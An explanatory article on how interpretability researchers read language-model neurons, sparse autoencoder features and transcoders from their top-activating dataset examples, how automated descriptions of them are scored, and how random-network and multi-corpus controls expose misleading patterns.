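# Reading what language-model layers compute from top-activating dataset examples

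## What are neurons, features and transforms in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Engineers choose this architecture, but training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody decides what each number is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers do once the model is trained.

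Researchers often study a language model by picking a small part of the network, running a large body of text through the model, and reading the passages on which that part is most active, called its top-activating examples. If these are all in Korean, the part probably has something to do with Korean. The part can be a neuron, a feature or a transform. Neurons are units of the model's own MLP layers. Features and transforms belong to a second network, which researchers train to describe or imitate the model.

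### One token's path through a block

A language model keeps a vector for each token, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which comes from a lookup table, and each layer adds the result of its computation to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless one of them adds a vector that cancels it.

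A block makes two such additions. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified:

x_mid = x + Attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention is the step that brings in information from elsewhere in the text. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head takes information from the vectors of earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's vector. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes a simple kind, the previous-token head. If the previous token's vector contains a direction that stands for some property X, the head adds a different direction to the current token's vector, which stands for "the previous token was X".

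The MLP layer then takes only this one vector as input. It can still respond to other tokens, because attention has already mixed the context into the vector. In "New York", once a previous-token head has run, the vector at "York" contains one direction for "York" and another for "the previous token was New". Suppose a neuron in the MLP layer scores one point for each of these directions and needs more than 1.5 points to become active. It will be active on "York" in "New York" and inactive on "York" in "Duke of York".

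In most transformers this can happen from the first block on. The Pythia models are a partial exception because they compute attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input, so their first MLP layer receives only the embedding.

### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

On paper an MLP layer is two large matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write it as a sum over neurons, which is much easier to study:

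MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Neuron i has an input direction kᵢ and an output direction vᵢ. The dot product x · kᵢ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, so it is large when x points the same way as kᵢ. The function f turns that number into the neuron's activation. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The layer then scales vᵢ by the activation and adds it to the residual stream. (The formula leaves out the bias, a constant that shifts each dot product and so sets thresholds like the 1.5 above.)

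The input direction determines when and how strongly the neuron is active, and the output direction determines what it adds to the layer's output. Geva and colleagues call these two vectors keys and values, by analogy with a lookup memory. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, about 37,000 in all. One neuron's output direction raises the scores of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi" as next tokens.

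Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo complicate this a little. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain that a neuron in these models has two input vectors, and that its activation is a product:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish behaves much like ReLU, so the first factor acts roughly as a switch. The second factor can have either sign, so a gated neuron can add its output vector in some contexts and subtract it in others. Anyone who reads only the passages with the highest positive activations will miss the contexts in which it subtracts. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. They also show that a strongly active gated neuron still responds to roughly one input direction, which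 is the sum of its two input vectors when the activation is positive and their difference when it is negative.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons respond to more than one recognisable thing, which is the main reason to study anything other than neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. According to this hypothesis, text may have many more useful properties than a layer has neurons, and the layer can represent them by giving each property its own direction, with the directions almost at right angles to one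 another. Because the angles are not exact, the presence of one property makes others seem slightly present too, which is called interference. Interference stays low if each property is absent from most text, since two overlapping properties then seldom occur together. In one of the paper's toy networks, with five artificial properties and only two dimensions, training produced directions for just two properties when all five were constantly present, but for all five when they were rare enough.

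*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each represent one property of a text. If only the first property is present, with strength 1, the dot products of the resulting vector with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the strengths of all three properties exactly. But if all three properties are present with equal strength, their vectors add up to zero, so the result is the same as for a text with none of them.

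Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Two properties can have directions at right angles, so that they don't interfere, and both excite the same two neurons because those directions sit at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

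Neurons may also be better units than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons account for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour in matching a verb to its subject. This explanation is about as compact as one built from sparse autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest examples are about as clear as those of a transcoder feature, but that the neuron is less clear than the feature when weaker activations are included.

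### Features and transforms

Still, polysemantic neurons were the main reason why researchers began to train replacements for them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector h from some point in the model and computes

ĥ = W_dec ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec

and researchers train it to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Copying a vector would be trivial without some restriction. In an SAE the restriction is sparsity: the hidden layer is much wider than h, but training penalises activity, so that only a few hidden units are active at a time. Each hidden unit is a feature. Its row of W_enc, the encoder vector, determines when it is active, and its column of W_dec, the decoder vector, is what it contributes to the reconstruction. In an early demonstration, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

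A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It takes the MLP layer's input x and computes

ŷ = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

and the aim of training is to bring ŷ close to MLP(x), the output of the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the two, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. An SAE, in other words, gives a new description of a vector that the model has already computed. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation and can stand in for the MLP layer. It is really an MLP layer itself, only far wider and mostly inactive.

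The word "feature" is a little optimistic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the hidden units of transcoders because of the part these units play in the computation. Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" for the hidden units of an SAE because researchers still have to establish whether those units match anything in the model.

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, proposes another replacement for the MLP layer, built from transforms. Each transform has a gate that switches it on for only some inputs. An active feature adds a multiple of one fixed vector, whereas an active transform applies a matrix to the layer's input, so the direction of the vector it adds depends on that input.

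### L0, rank and the Jacobian

To compare a replacement with the original layer, researchers need a few quantities that are easiest to see in a transcoder small enough to work out by hand. Let the vectors have two entries, x₁ and x₂, and let the transcoder have three features and no output bias:

- Feature A has activation ReLU(x₁ − 1) and decoder vector (0, 3).
- Feature B has activation ReLU(x₂ − 2) and decoder vector (1, 0).
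- Feature C has activation ReLU(−x₁) and decoder vector (1, 1).

On a token with input (2, 1), only A is active, with activation 1, and the output is (0, 3). On a token with input (2, 4), A has activation 1 and B has activation 2, and the output is (2, 3). L0 is the average number of components active on a token, which is 1.5 across these two tokens. For a transcoder on a real model, Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position.

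The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how small changes in the input change the output. It has one row per output entry and one column per input entry. At the first token, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises A's activation to 1.1 and the second output entry to 3.3, while a small change in x₂ has no effect, so the rows are (0, 0) and (3, 0). At the second token, where B is also active, the rows are (0, 1) and (3, 0).

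The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. At the first token, only the second entry of the output can change, so the Jacobian has rank 1. At the second token, both entries can change independently, so the rank is 2. Each active feature adds at most one to the rank, so the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of features active on that token. Lindsey and colleagues point to this limit as a weakness of transcoders. A single active transform can add more than one to the rank, because the matrix it applies can have a high rank.

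The Jacobian is useful because two layers can produce the same output for an input but depend on that input in different ways. Suppose the original MLP layer computes (0, 3x₂). At the first token its output is (0, 3), which the toy transcoder matches. But the layer's Jacobian there has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). The match is a coincidence, since the layer's output depends on x₂ while the transcoder's depends on x₁. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compare Jacobians to measure how faithfully a replacement reproduces the layer's computation. Their score is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, which is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other and 0 in this toy case.

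### When a component is active, and what it then does

A neuron's activation depends on its input direction, a feature's on its encoder vector, and a transform's on its gate. The neuron's output direction, the feature's decoder vector and the transform's matrix affect only what the component does once it is active. Top-activating examples are passages ranked by activation, so they are direct evidence of when a component is active but only indirect evidence of what it does. Dunefsky and colleagues note that feature activations depend only on the encoder vectors. Replacing every decoder vector in a trained transcoder with random numbers would make the transcoder's output useless, but every feature would keep the same top-activating examples on the same model and text.

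Real neurons raise the same problem. Gerstner and Schütze describe neurons that detect a direction, such as the one for "review" as the likely next word, and add more of it to the residual stream. Others detect the same kind of direction and remove it. Two neurons with identical input vectors and opposite output vectors would have identical top-activating examples, but their effects would cancel. In the 12 models they examined, neurons that strengthen what they detect dominate in the early-middle layers, while later layers tend to have more neurons that weaken it. In intermediate cases, a neuron detects one thing and writes something related, such as Dublin in response to Ireland. A researcher who reads that neuron's examples will find Ireland in them but may not realize that the neuron writes Dublin.

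Top-activating examples leave even more unexplained about what a transform does. Lindsey and colleagues found a transform that is active on Spanish text, and its examples show this clearly. They do not show what the matrix does to the vectors of that text, and there is no single output vector to inspect instead, because a transform has no fixed output direction.

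## How do researchers collect top-activating examples and describe what they share?

The same procedure works for neurons, features and transforms because it needs only one number per token, which is the activation for a neuron or feature and the gate for a transform. Researchers collect the passages where this number is highest, and a person or a second language model describes what the passages have in common. Almost any handful of passages has something in common, so researchers usually also test whether the description predicts where the component is active in other text.

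### Collecting the passages

Researchers start by cutting a corpus into short passages. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this to study all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because this chat model was first trained on web text, they combined a million chat conversations with 10 billion tokens of web pages. Each passage had at most 95 tokens, including 30 for the standard opening of a Llama chat.

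They ran the model on these passages and recorded each neuron's activation at each token. A passage's score for a neuron is the neuron's highest activation on any token in the passage, so a passage with one token that activates the neuron strongly ranks above a passage with a dozen tokens that activate it mildly. They kept the highest-scoring passages for each neuron.

Because Llama's gated neurons can also have negative activations, Choi and colleagues collected a separate set of passages for those. For one neuron, the passages with the most positive activations contain phrases like "east coast" and "eastern sierra", while those with the most negative activations are about places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound.

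Finally, researchers trim long passages to a window around the token with the highest activation and highlight the tokens on which the component is active. Without highlighting, a reader of six passages about hospitals can't tell whether the component responds to the topic or to the commas.

### Choices that change the result

Researchers can find top-activating examples for a component only if the corpus contains text that activates it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B and a set of SAEs with about 131,000 features each. On average, 15% of the features in a layer were never active. When they switched to the Pile, which was closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% were never active.

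The results depend on how much text the model receives at a time and how much of each passage the reader sees. Paulo and colleagues gave the model 256 tokens at a time. When they considered 1,024 instead, the share of features that were never active on the web text fell from 15% to 5%. They showed the reader 32 tokens, which they expect to work badly for features that depend on longer stretches of text.

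Researchers use between five and about forty examples, depending on the project. More examples improve the descriptions slightly, but in tests by Paulo and colleagues the gain soon levelled off.

The most important choice is probably which part of the activation range to sample. The simplest option is to take only the passages that activate the component most strongly. In quantile sampling, researchers instead sort all the passages that activate the component by strength, split them into (say) ten groups of equal size, and draw the same number from each. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling only the top produces concise, specific descriptions that fit the strongest examples but fail on weaker ones. Descriptions based on the whole range cover more, but are sometimes too vague to be useful.

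Strong activations are usually easier to interpret, and Choi and colleagues chose them because earlier work had learned a lot from them. But Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activations account for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and that weaker ones often come from very different inputs.

### From image networks to language models

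Researchers first developed automatic descriptions for image networks. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) cites several such methods, including Network Dissection (2017), which matches each unit against a fixed list of labelled concepts. A later method, MILAN (2022), writes a free-form description of the image regions that activate a unit.

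With language models, people mostly read the examples themselves, which is slow when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 read the examples instead, for all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Other researchers soon adapted the approach to SAE features, and in 2024 Paulo and colleagues estimated that describing a million of them would cost $200.

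The method of Bills and colleagues uses three models. The subject model is the one under study. The explainer reads top-activating examples from the subject and writes a short description. The simulator sees only the description and some text, and predicts the component's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Lee and colleagues, the examples came from 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, and the explainer saw the best five. (Class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000 excerpts and the best 20.)

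The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. Because correlation ignores scale, the simulator only has to get the pattern right. Bills and colleagues often computed the score on a mix of top-activating and random passages, since most neurons are inactive on most text and random passages alone would contain few activations to predict.

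Most of the scores were low. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, well under 1% of the total. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident descriptions.

A low score can come from a poor description rather than from the neuron itself, though. Choi and colleagues had their explainer write many descriptions of each neuron and kept the best. For one neuron in the last layer of Llama, the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

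The format of the examples can also matter. Bills and colleagues gave the explainer a list with one token and its activation on each line, which takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text and is hard to read. Lee and colleagues replaced this with the plain passage followed by a list of its most active tokens. The average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.21 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but the format made no significant difference with GPT-4.

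### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed treating the description as a classifier instead, which should separate passages where the component is active from passages where it isn't. They test this in two main ways.

In detection, a judge (usually a language model) reads the description and a few passages without highlights, then decides whether the component is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, some passages have highlights on the tokens where the component is active, others have highlights on different tokens, and the judge decides which passages are highlighted correctly.

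If half the passages are active, guessing gets half right, so chance is 0.5. Paulo and colleagues checked this by pairing features with random descriptions, and the median score was 0.51 on both tests. When the two groups differ in size, researchers use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages the judge accepts and the share of inactive ones it rejects. Some report the AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one. Chance is also 0.5 for balanced accuracy and AUC.

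With 100 passages per feature, detection takes about 17,000 input tokens, against 105,000 for the cheaper version of simulation.

The same description can score very differently on fuzzing and detection. Paulo and colleagues discuss a feature that is active on words like "is needed" in "This is needed because". Its description was, roughly, verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal prose. This scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the highlighted words fit the description. It scored 0.43 on detection because nearly every English passage contains such verbs, so the description doesn't help identify which passages activate the feature.

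### A worked example

Suppose a feature has these six examples, drawn from across its activation range, with the active token in bold and its activation in brackets:

- a **9**-year-old girl from Leeds won the prize (9.2)
- the **14**-year-old went missing on Friday (8.8)
- the driver, **34**, is in hospital (6.1)
- my grandfather died at **81** after a short illness (4.7)
- she turned **30** in March and moved to Lisbon (3.9)
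- you have to be **18** to rent a car here (2.0)

A reasonable description is "a number that gives a person's age". Someone who saw only the two strongest examples might write "the number in '-year-old'", and a careless explainer might write only "a number". The table shows a judge's answers for all three descriptions on ten new passages, five of them active.

| Test passage | Really active? | "a number that gives a person's age" | "a number" | "the number in '-year-old'" |
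|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Ruiz, 52, teaches chemistry | yes | yes | yes | no |
| a 6-year-old boy found the coin | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| I only learned to swim at 40 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| the twins will be 3 in May | yes | yes | yes | no |
| half price for anyone over 65 | yes | no | yes | no |
| the train leaves from platform 4 | no | no | yes | no |
| add 200 grams of flour | no | no | yes | no |
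| the bridge is 120 years old | no | no | yes | no |
| the committee met in private | no | no | no | no |
| their new album sold badly | no | no | no | no |
| **Detection score** | | **0.9** | **0.7** | **0.6** |

The reasonable description loses one point because the judge reads "over 65" as a pricing rule. "A number" has perfect recall (it matches all 5 active passages) but poor precision (only 5 of the 8 passages it matches are active). "The number in '-year-old'" has perfect precision but matches only one of the 5 active passages.

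These scores depend on the inactive passages as much as on the description. If all five had contained no numbers, like the last two, "a number" would have scored 1.0 and beaten the better description. This is a weakness of detection. According to Paulo and colleagues, most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so inactive passages chosen at random rarely contain a near miss. Testing with random passages therefore lowers the scores of narrow descriptions more reliably than those of broad ones. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, has experimented with a harder test that takes the inactive passages from features with similar decoder vectors.

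Both kinds of error occur with real features. Paulo and colleagues found one that is active on "buffer" but also on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". A description written from its top examples mentioned only buffers and scored 0.74 on detection, while one written from the whole range of activations scored 0.93. Another feature is active on passages about food, often leftovers. The description from its top examples was good and scored 0.89. The description from the wider sample was about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and it scored 0.54, hardly better than chance.

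### Tests that need no written description

When a description scores badly, it is hard to tell whether the explainer missed a pattern or the component has no clear one. Some tests avoid this problem by showing the judge the examples themselves.

In August 2024, Jack Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic described two of these. In the sort evaluation, the judge (Claude 3 Haiku) is given the top-activating examples of two features and one further passage, and must pick the feature more likely to be active on that passage. Chance accuracy is 50%. The test is harder if the two features are closely related. One reason for developing it was that SAEs often contain clusters of features that seem to mean the same thing but are active in different contexts.

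In their contrastive evaluation, a model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. The researchers pick a feature that is active on one sentence but not the other. The judge sees the feature's top examples and guesses which sentence activated it, again with a 50% chance of being right by luck. This catches a problem that top examples tend to hide: a feature that seems to be about flowers can be active on one description of a flower and inactive on another.

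Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted a test that researchers have used on topic models since 2009. In their version, intruder detection, a judge sees five passages with highlighted tokens. The feature is active in four of them. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and its highlights are placed on random tokens. The judge has to find the intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

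The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features from SAEs on a small model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time on the strongest examples. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, which suggests that these activations aren't just noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. People mostly did better than Claude, so it probably wasn't finding patterns that people can't see.

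The same paper has another test, example embedding, which takes less compute because it doesn't use a large language model as a judge. A small embedding model turns each passage into a vector. For a new active passage, the researchers compute how much closer it is on average to other active passages than to inactive ones, and they do the reverse for a new inactive passage. They combine these differences into an AUC, where chance is 0.5. Ready-made embedding models did poorly, possibly because they ignored the highlights, so Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned one for the task.

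### How much the scores depend on the procedure

A component's scores vary a lot with the procedure. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored SAE features from two models while changing the corpus, the random draw of example passages, the explainer, or the wording of the description. Average scores usually changed little. But between two random draws from the same corpus, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped about as much as they would by chance, and so did the ten with the highest simulation scores. Together, these procedural choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did.

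Detection was the most stable of the tests that van der Ben and colleagues compared. Even when they only reworded the description, lasting differences between features accounted for just a quarter or so of the variation in fuzzing scores, compared with over 80% for detection. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). The two studies used different subject models and judges, and van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether scores are consistent, not whether they are right. It is safest not to rely on fuzzing alone. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes such scores should at least name the corpus and the explainer, say how many examples they used and how they chose them, and repeat the draw.

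### What public tools show

Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up the features of many open models, offers several kinds of automatic description. One, *np_max-act*, gives the explainer top-activating passages, trimmed to 24 tokens around the strongest token, along with that token itself. Another, *np_max-act-logits*, adds the ten tokens whose next-token scores the component raises most. It is an attempt to copy the method Anthropic used to label features in its circuit-tracing work.

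The explainer can also receive a list of the tokens that come right after the token with the strongest activation. For a feature that is active on "fact", Neuronpedia's list includes "ories", "sheets" and "ually". The list shows that the feature is active on "fact" in "factories" as well as "factually", so a description like "factual claims" would be wrong.

Choi and colleagues' Transluce database also relies on top-activating examples. Its explainer receives 10 to 20 of them at a time, and its descriptions are scored on 20 other top-activating passages plus five random ones. *NeuronScope* (2026) also starts from top-activating passages, but gives each neuron several descriptions, one for each kind of text it responds to.

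EleutherAI's open-source library, delphi, can sample examples from a feature's whole activation range, and Neuronpedia hosts descriptions from that project as well as its own. Two labels there may therefore describe different parts of a feature's range. A short label from *np_max-act* is a guess about only the strongest activations.

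## When do top-activating examples mislead?

Top-activating examples can suggest a spurious pattern, because the top passages in any ranking of a corpus often resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with the component. They can also show a real but incomplete pattern, because the strongest examples are a small and sometimes odd sample of the text that activates the component. Researchers catch spurious patterns by comparing several corpora and using random controls. To catch incomplete ones, they look at weaker activations, sort the examples into groups, or test the component on new text.

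### One coordinate, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how convincing a spurious pattern can be. BERT is a 2018 language model that reads a whole sentence at once. It puts a special token at the start of every input, and the researchers used the final layer's vector at that token as a summary of the sentence. They call each of the vector's 768 entries a neuron, although it is a coordinate of a vector and not a hidden unit of an MLP layer.

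They computed this vector for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. Then they ranked the sentences by one coordinate at a time.

The top-activating examples for "neuron 221" show a different pattern in each dataset. The top Quora questions ask what a song by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash means. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset begin with a date and report an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, somebody takes out an object, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who saw only one of these datasets would probably have labelled the coordinate with confidence.

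To find out how common this is, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any property that several of the sentences shared. Two people read each set. Some sets were the top ten for one of 25 randomly chosen coordinates. Others were the top ten for one of 33 random directions, which mix all 768 entries in random proportions. Another 29 sets were random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which sets these were.

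| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| chance | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The samples are small, but the gap between 14% and 80% is too large to be an accident, so the top-ranked sentences do have something in common. However, this is just as true of a random direction, which nobody would expect to represent anything. The patterns also changed with the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted about 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four corpora.

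### Why a random direction has a pattern

Top-activating sentences tend to share a topic because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. Sentences on one topic therefore form a cluster, and the sentences furthest out in a given direction tend to come from the same few clusters.

Suppose the vectors had only two entries. A corpus of questions has a cluster about songs near (5, 1) and one about mathematics near (1, 5). An encyclopedia has a cluster of dated events near (4, −3) and one about villages near (−2, −4). If we rank by the first entry, the top questions are all about songs and the top encyclopedia sentences are all dated events. Those clusters rank highest because they lie furthest in that direction, not because the first entry stands for songs or dates. Almost any other direction would also have some cluster furthest along it.

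Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this account. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, so the corpora occupy different regions. The team also compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. The overlap between the two sets was small everywhere, but it was more than twice as large when annotators had found a pattern (0.026) as when they had not (0.010).

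Unusual sentences add to the illusion but don't explain it. The most remote 1% of the Quora questions took 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 coordinates. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most remote 1%, or even 10%. Annotators also differed a lot in how readily they saw patterns, with one recording 0.56 per set and another 1.6.

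Some coordinates do track the same thing in every corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each of four corpora into five groups by activation and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Chance alone should produce such a trend for 1.7% of the pairs of coordinate and token. The trend appeared for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single corpus, and for 1.9% in all four corpora at once. If the corpora were independent, chance would produce a trend in all four for fewer than one in ten million pairs. The tokens are often common words such as "can", "is" and "she", which a reader of ten top-activating sentences about songs would hardly notice.

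It is unclear how far this applies to the components in other studies. Every sentence has some value on every coordinate of BERT's vector, and training does little to align meanings with single coordinates. An MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, and an SAE feature is inactive on most text, so there is more reason to expect them to differ from random directions. Testing this would require a new control.

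### Comparing several corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on more than one corpus. This costs little and would have exposed neuron 221 at once.

It is better to read the top examples from each corpus separately than to pool the corpora, because a pooled list can come entirely from one corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that promote one particular next token, argues that it may avoid the illusion partly because its text comes from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Each set of top prompts did include at least two of these datasets. But the paper concedes that if a neuron activates most strongly in only one kind of text, its top prompts might all come from one dataset. This would have happened often in BERT. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a coordinate's ten highest activations in one corpus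 with its ten highest in another, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one corpus.

A feature's top examples can show different patterns in different corpora even when its label is right. A feature for comments in Python code will have no strong examples in a corpus of novels, so the highest-ranked passages there will be noise. A comparison between corpora therefore needs to include activation strengths as well as passages. If the top examples in the second corpus activate the feature about as strongly as those in the first but show a different pattern, that is evidence against the label.

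Shi and colleagues point out that checking a label against a second corpus can rule it out if it fits only the first, but agreement between the corpora doesn't show that the model uses the direction for anything.

### Features of a model that has learned nothing

For SAE features, a natural control is to train the SAE on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of three random versions:

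- Pythia as it was before any training;
- Pythia with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each weight matrix kept its original mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place.

They also needed a condition in which the scores should fail, so they kept the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. The input then held no information about which token it was.

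Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and also judged the fuzzing test, which uses highlighted tokens. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while scores for the scrambled input were near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained ones. This difference fits an older result from Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, where such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

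A random network can have clear features because its weights, though random, are fixed. The vector for a given token therefore stays fairly similar wherever the token occurs, and an SAE can learn to pick it out. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature in layer 12 is active on the word "trainers", whether it means tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. In a version with random weights and embeddings, a feature in layer 20 is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions". Labels that predict these activations are easy to write. With the scrambled input, the scores fall sharply because there is no stable vector to find.

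Heap and colleagues also suggest that a random network may pass on superposition already present in its input. If the input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active properties and the columns of D are their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the sparse strengths z unchanged. In toy experiments, a random two-layer network sometimes made the sparse structure more pronounced. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects matters more in a real transformer.

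### Measuring how abstract a feature is

The fuzzing scores hid a difference that was plain in the examples, so Heap and colleagues looked for a number that would show it. They took each feature's top-activating examples and computed how its activation was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the total activation that falls on token t, the entropy of the feature is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

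The feature for "trainers" has an entropy of 0 because all its activation is on one token. A feature with equal activation on eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was usually lower, and features in later layers were no more complex than those in early ones. But the scrambled input produced high entropy throughout, with features that nobody could describe. High entropy can therefore mean that a feature is either abstract or meaningless.

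Features with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score are the useful cases, because they activate on many different tokens and a description still predicts their activation. Heap and colleagues found such features in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model. In the random versions of the model, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description predicted its activation.

The measure is rough, and Heap and colleagues present it as a first attempt. It treats "Fest" and "fest" as two unrelated tokens, so a feature for one word in several spellings looks more abstract than it is. It also doesn't account for context, so a feature that is active only on "bank", and only in passages about rivers, has an entropy of 0.

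### What the random controls refute

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises part of the SAE instead of the model. It freezes either the encoder vectors or the decoder vectors at their random starting values and trains the rest of the SAE on a real model. The resulting features also have clear labels, such as time expressions about future events and deadlines. Shi and colleagues report that these SAEs score 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

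Freezing the SAE's encoder is a better test of top-activating examples than freezing its decoder, because those examples depend only on the encoder vectors. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when each feature should be active. If the encoder is frozen instead, the input directions stay random and training can adjust little more than thresholds, so the test is much like the one with random directions in BERT.

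Together, these controls show that clear examples or a high average score do not establish that a component is something the model learned. The controls do not show that the labels are wrong. The "trainers" feature does activate on "trainers", whereas the song label for neuron 221 fails when the corpus changes. The controls also do not show that SAEs find nothing in a trained model beyond what they find in a random one, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim this.

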